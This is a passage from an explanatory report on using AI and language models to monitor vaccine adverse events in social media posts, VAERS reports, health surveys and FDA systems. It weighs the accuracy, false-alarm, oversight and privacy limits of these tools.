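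Masking can also affect posts. Soteria collected only posts that mentioned a COVID-19 vaccine, so it had no flu or shingles vaccines for comparison. It could have shown that people mentioned clots more often with adenovirus vector vaccines than with mRNA vaccines, but comparing brands could not have revealed a problem common to all COVID-19 vaccines. Adding posts about other vaccines would help only in part, because people write quite differently about a new vaccine during a pandemic than about a yearly flu shot.

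### Testing against settled questions

A fairer test would leave VAERS out of the scoring and use questions that controlled studies have already settled. It would include both confirmed adverse reactions, such as clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine and myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, and events that vaccines don't cause, such as sunburn from Morris's list, for which any alarm would be false.

The team would first set its rule for raising an alarm, then run the system on stored posts week by week, using only posts written by the end of each week. For each confirmed reaction, it would record whether the alarm came before the first official announcement and the first press report, and whether the posts that triggered it described patients. It would also count alarms about harmless events to measure how much a safety officer would have had to investigate to get those early warnings.

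Testing whether counts of posts reveal real safety problems is hard, mainly because researchers have confirmed few rare reactions to vaccines since social media became popular. If a test included only five such reactions and a system found three of them early, its success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%.

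## Automated reading of official reports, and how health agencies use it

Reading VAERS reports avoids some, but not all, of the hardest problems in reading social media. Nobody has to search millions of posts to find the reports, and the form has a field for which vaccine the person had.

| | Report to VAERS | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| How it reaches a monitor | Someone sends it in | Researchers have to search for it |
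| Who writes it | Patients, relatives, clinicians, manufacturers | Patients and relatives, among many people commenting on the news |
| Vaccine and dates | Separate fields on the form | Only if the writer mentions them |
| Medical detail | Sometimes test results and diagnoses | Usually symptoms in everyday words |
| Follow-up | Staff can contact the reporter | Seldom possible |

Nearly every official report describes a health problem, so low prevalence doesn't reduce precision as it does with social media posts. At the error rates VAEM-Mine's classifier had on its combined test set, precision would be 0.15 if 1.45% of texts contained an adverse event, but above 0.99 if 95% did.

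The vaccine field also makes it easier to link a problem to a product, unless the person got two vaccines on the same day, because the form will then list both.

Official reports are still self-selected, and they don't prove that the event happened as described. Knowingly filing a false VAERS report with intent to mislead is a federal offence, according to the trade site Pharma Now, but the law doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Poor grammar and heavy use of abbreviations in the reports also hampered earlier software, according to *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation*, an account of FDA research. The agency responded with a program that relies less on grammar.

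### Extracting details from VAERS reports

VAERS reports already carry MedDRA terms, so a safety officer can count events without AI, but the text contains details that the terms leave out. One report used in *AE-GPT* describes a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome who needed help with breathing eight days after the first symptoms and was later paralysed in all four limbs. A neurologist's note confirmed the diagnosis based on an unfinished test. A list of terms could include the syndrome and the breathing failure, but it wouldn't show their order or that the test was incomplete.

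Li and colleagues tested whether language models could extract six kinds of detail from VAERS reports: nervous system problems, other health problems, tests, treatments, social circumstances such as smoking, and expressions of time such as "for 3 days". They used 91 reports from 1990 to 2016 in which people had marked these details. All the reports were about influenza vaccines and involved Guillain-Barré syndrome or symptoms often linked with it.

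The researchers compared versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first prompted the models, then fine-tuned all of them except GPT-4, which could not yet be fine-tuned. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which they named AE-GPT, did best, with F1 scores of 0.704 for strict matching and 0.816 for relaxed matching.

Those scores cover all six kinds of phrase, so neither measures how well the model found adverse events alone. They also come from only about 19 reports, because the other 72 were used for training. All 91 concerned one group of serious symptoms, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would read reports of a rash or a fever. The models are now several generations old.

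This doesn't clearly show that official reports are easier to extract from than posts. In the later study of ensembles, which used mostly tweets, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a strict F1 of 0.716 for all phrases. That study covered only vaccines, doses and adverse events, whereas AE-GPT also had to recognise tests and treatments, so either source could still be easier despite the similar scores.

A more recent pilot study, *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, found lower scores. It compared BioBERT, fine-tuned on labelled reports, with Llama-4, a much larger model that received only a prompt. On VAERS reports, BioBERT scored 0.53 and Llama-4 scored 0.31. On FDA reports, mostly about medicines, the scores were 0.54 and 0.42. The FDA test used only about 160 reports, a fifth of the roughly 800 that were labelled. Both tests penalised wrong phrase boundaries,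 which again puts a prompted model at a disadvantage unless its prompt includes the annotation rules.

Better prompts may close much of this gap. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes a study in which GPT-4, given prompts designed to correct its errors, scored 0.921 at extracting adverse reactions, higher than fine-tuned versions of Llama and DeepSeek on the same texts. Llama-4 was only one prompted model, so its poor results in the comparison with BioBERT on these reports don't show that agencies have to fine-tune.

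### Free-text answers to health surveys

Some programmes ask vaccinated people about their health rather than waiting for reports. CDC's v-safe, which began with the COVID-19 vaccines, sends vaccinated volunteers links to short surveys, where they tick boxes for common symptoms and can describe anything else in their own words.

People who feel well can answer too, so analysts can calculate what share of respondents had a fever, which they can't do with VAERS or social media. The tick boxes already record common symptoms, so AI has the harder task of finding unlisted symptoms in the free text. Respondents are still volunteers, and those who feel ill may be more likely to keep answering.

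South Korea has a similar source. *Identifying adverse reactions following COVID-19 vaccination in Korea* used text analysis to group people's descriptions of their health after vaccination. Cold-like symptoms became more common in the answers over time, and people often mentioned them with pain. Some of these may have been ordinary colds, which people are more likely to catch the longer a survey continues.

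The answers often mixed several complaints, so the researchers could not analyse injection-site problems separately from those affecting the whole body. They suggest that unclear survey questions may have been partly responsible. An agency that runs its own survey can fix this by asking about the arm and the rest of the body separately, but it cannot do that with social media posts.

### VaxPulse in Victoria

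The Australian state of Victoria has added online discussion to SAEFVIC, an existing vaccine safety service that collects and assesses reports of adverse events. *VaxPulse* (Javed, Khademi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also gathers comments from X, Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, and Google search trends.

VaxPulse first uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and GPT-4o to sort comments into general discussion of vaccines, personal experiences and irrelevant material. It also identifies the vaccine, classifies each comment as positive, neutral or negative, and groups comments by subject. Between August 2023 and July 2024, the team collected 871,596 comments, of which 819,388 remained after cleaning and 705,145 were about COVID-19 vaccines.

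The published accuracy of 93% is for judging the tone of comments, not for finding side effects. A 7% error rate would mean about 49,000 misjudged COVID-19 comments, which is large compared with the roughly 70,000 (9.87%) classified as negative. When the first model was unsure about a comment, the team sent it to GPT-4o, which improved the result, but the paper doesn't give the final figure.

Its counts by subject can't be used as counts of patients either. One group of 1,844 comments, titled "Blood Clot Concerns and Experiences", combines people who had clots with people who feared them. In earlier work on COVID-19 vaccine discussions in 2021, the team found that bots wrote 23.72% of tweets and amplified the adverse events that people had posted about.

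This matters less than it would in Soteria, because VaxPulse mainly exists to help health officials respond to public worries. The clearest example is irregular menstrual cycles, which were the subject of 5,023 comments, with a peak of about 1,200 in May 2024. SAEFVIC had found an association between COVID-19 vaccination and menstrual changes. Some people felt that clinicians had dismissed them, so the service made TikTok and Instagram videos explaining that the changes were temporary.

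Javed and colleagues don't claim that the comments revealed the problem first. For SAEFVIC's purpose, 5,000 worried comments are a good reason to publish an explanation, whether or not the commenters were ill, but a safety officer trying to estimate a risk would need to know how many of them were ill.

### What the FDA already automates

The FDA says it processes about 6 million adverse event reports a year for all the products it regulates. One of its established uses of AI is finding duplicate reports. *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI tools, describes a program that reads the text of all past and incoming medicine reports.

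Software is well suited to finding duplicate reports because two reports about the same patient usually describe similar events. FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025) describes a study that compared pairs of reports using cosine similarity, the measure described earlier for matching phrases to medical terms. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicates and 0.48 for other pairs. With a cut-off of 0.73, the method caught 96% of duplicates and correctly rejected 96% of the other pairs.

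The method would perform worse in routine use than those figures suggest, because duplicates are rare among all pairs of reports. If 1 pair in 1,000 is a duplicate, the method will probably find it but will also flag about 40 of the other 999. Comparing only reports with the same sex, a similar age and the same product would help a lot. The FDA's slides present the method as support for expert review, which seems the right use.

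In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports that it had kept in seven databases. Fiscus explains in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that people still report to VAERS in the same way, and that AEMS displays the reports on a public page that refreshes daily. Some coverage nevertheless described AEMS as a replacement for VAERS.

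AI helps digitize reports and remove personal details from them, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. These are modest tasks compared with deciding whether a vaccine has a problem. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* noted that the FDA had not made clear how it would assess the credibility of reports it publishes so quickly.

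Faster publication also has drawbacks. The AEMS page leaves out much of the text and the outcomes, as Fiscus points out, so someone who looks up a vaccine sees how many reports mention a death but little about how the people died. CDC's own search tool has more detail but is harder to use. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), its advice to drug companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects more people to misread the data, and more questions from campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers. Daily counts could also affect social media monitoring. If a rise in reports becomes news the same day, people will post about it, and their posts will then seem to confirm the reports.

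### The language model tool for VAERS

The US government's most disputed AI project in this field began as a search aid, which the FDA started developing in-house in December 2023. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, from the department's 2024 list of AI tools, describes software that lets FDA reviewers query VAERS as questions arise and get customised results.

The department's list for 2025, released early in 2026, describes a more ambitious purpose for what appears to be the same tool. According to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, first published by Wired, the tool would find patterns in VAERS and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines. HHS had not deployed it at that time, and no later announcement of its use has appeared.

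The public record shows few safeguards. The 2024 entry classed the tool as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting", the two categories for which federal rules then required extra precautions. It listed the privacy assessment as "ongoing" and the documentation available for review within the agency as limited. These light safeguards may have been reasonable for a search aid whose results an expert would check, but a system used to identify possible new vaccine harms deserves a stricter assessment because it could influence policy.

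Much of the criticism concerns who would use the results. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has long criticised vaccines, and experts told Wired that he could use the tool's hypotheses to support his views. The paediatrician Paul Offit pointed out that VAERS has no control group. Leslie Lenert, who founded a CDC centre for health informatics, said that some people at the FDA were already treating VAERS as more than exploratory. The story cites a memo in which Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, reportedly blamed COVID-19 vaccines for the deaths of at least 10 children without giving evidence. FDA staff had previously reviewed those deaths.

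There is also a good case for the tool. Its development began more than a year before Kennedy took office, and government scientists have searched VAERS with older language-processing software for years. The physician Jesse Goodman told Wired that large language models could detect unknown safety problems. He also expected many false alerts that skilled people would have to investigate, and he worried about staff cuts at the CDC.

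The number of false alarms grows with the number of comparisons the tool makes. In the earlier example, 1,000 harmless combinations of vaccine and event produced about 25 false alarms. If the tool also splits each combination by sex and five age groups, it makes 10,000 comparisons and produces about 250 false alarms. A language model can easily suggest further divisions by dose, season or medical history, and can write a plausible biological explanation for any of them.

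To reduce this risk, the tool could list every hypothesis it tested, including those that turned up no pattern, so that reviewers could judge how surprising a pattern was. Reviewers could then test the promising hypotheses on other data, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, because the reports that suggested a pattern can't independently confirm it. The simpler search function could show the exact query and the matching reports, so that a reviewer could catch an invented or miscounted result.

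### More reports from October 2026

In October 2026 HHS announced changes that could greatly increase the number of reports. Besides the proposed payments to physicians, HHS will require electronic health records to capture adverse events after vaccination, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026). The National Institutes of Health also opened a clinic to treat and study people who report health problems after vaccines.

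Adding data from health records could improve VAERS reports, since the records contain test results, diagnoses and dates, but it would also make counts from before and after the change hard to compare. A model trained on older reports would have to process much longer text copied from medical notes, as well as short messages typed on phones, so its old test score would no longer apply.

The clinic could verify what illness its patients have, which no software can do from a post. But Jake Scott, in the CIDRAP opinion piece, objects that the clinic would collect people's beliefs about what caused their illness without verifying those beliefs. Examining only patients who believe a vaccine harmed them can't show whether the illness is equally common in unvaccinated people.

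### What companies have to report

Drug and vaccine companies must pass on reports of side effects that reach them, including some from the internet. European rules require them to check websites and social media pages that they own, pay for or control. They don't have to search the rest of the internet, but if they learn of a possible adverse reaction on someone else's site, they have to assess whether it qualifies as a report. FDA guidance is much the same. AEMS did not change companies' reporting duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

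A valid report generally needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an event. The invented post "2nd dose of Moderna yesterday... my poor arm is dead" includes a product and an event. Whether it also has an identifiable patient and reporter depends on what the account reveals and whether anyone can confirm that a real person wrote it.

These rules were written for individual messages and fit mass monitoring badly. A company that runs a model over millions of posts may find thousands of possible reactions, most of them sore arms or news stories misread as reactions. Soteria kept only counts, which don't identify a patient or reporter. This protects privacy but prevents a serious case from becoming an official report.

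### What a human reviewer can check

A person who reads the posts behind a rising count can quickly remove shared articles, jokes and misread slang, but checking the medical facts is much harder.

| Question | In a post | In an official report |
|---|---|---|
| Did this person get the vaccine? | Usually only their word | Vaccination records, if staff obtain them |
| Did the problem start afterwards? | Only if the writer gives the timing | Dates on the form and in medical notes |
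| Is the diagnosis right? | Rarely possible to check | Test results, in some serious cases |
| Could something else explain it? | Rarely enough detail | Medical history and other medicines |
| Would it have happened anyway? | No way to tell | Seldom possible from one report |

The last question is the important one for a vaccine, and answering it usually takes a comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

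Researchers have tried using AI to help judge whether a medicine caused the event described in a single report. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used 215 FDA reports containing 1,562 medicine-event pairs. Four AI agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, searched the medical literature, checked product labels, judged whether a clinician could observe the event, and wrote an assessment. A person then used the agents' output to answer the ten questions of the Naranjo scale, which classifies a medicine's role as doubtful, possible, probable or definite.

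The final classification matched the experts' in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. The system was weakest at deciding whether something else could have caused the event. Agreement on that question was 85.4%, but the kappa was only 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

Even these results may be too favourable. In the study, a junior assessor drafted the expert answers and a junior assessor scored the AI's evidence. If this was the same person, their habits would have raised the agreement. The method also transfers poorly to vaccines, because the Naranjo scale includes questions about whether the patient got better after stopping the medicine and worse after taking it again. A vaccination can't be stopped once it has been given, and many people never get another dose.

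FDA officials have said that judging what caused an adverse event still requires human expertise, according to Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events*. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in decisions about medicines covers safety monitoring after approval. Under the guidance, a model needs more evidence the more a decision depends on it and the more serious a wrong decision would be. By that standard, a program that sorts reports for human review needs less testing than one that excludes some reports from review.

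Human reviewers can miss the AI's errors. Someone who approves hundreds of AI summaries a day may stop checking the original text, and a reviewer who sees only flagged reports can't notice the ones the AI missed. An agency could test for both problems by regularly adding known errors to the summaries and having staff read a random sample of the reports the AI didn't flag.

### Privacy and follow-up

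VAERS staff can call a clinician about a serious report because the form includes contact details and the person who filed it expected an agency to read it. Someone who posts on Reddit hasn't agreed to be contacted or to have an agency read the post. The post may also describe a child or parent who doesn't know it exists.

A public reply asking for medical details would draw attention to the poster's illness. A private message from an unfamiliar account could look like a scam, and some platforms let users block messages from strangers. European data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, so an agency or company needs a specific legal basis for collecting it, even when the post is public. Removing the username doesn't make a post anonymous, because anyone who searches for its exact words may find it.

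Keeping only the counts, as Sanofi did, greatly reduces this risk. An agency that wants to check for errors later could instead keep the posts in a secure system for a fixed period, let only a few reviewers read them, and publish totals.

An agency can follow up less intrusively by sending the writer a link to the official report form and inviting them to file a report, without asking about their health. Those who accept can give their consent and contact details. The agency would then have to avoid counting the post and the report as two patients, which is difficult if it has promised not to record who wrote the post.
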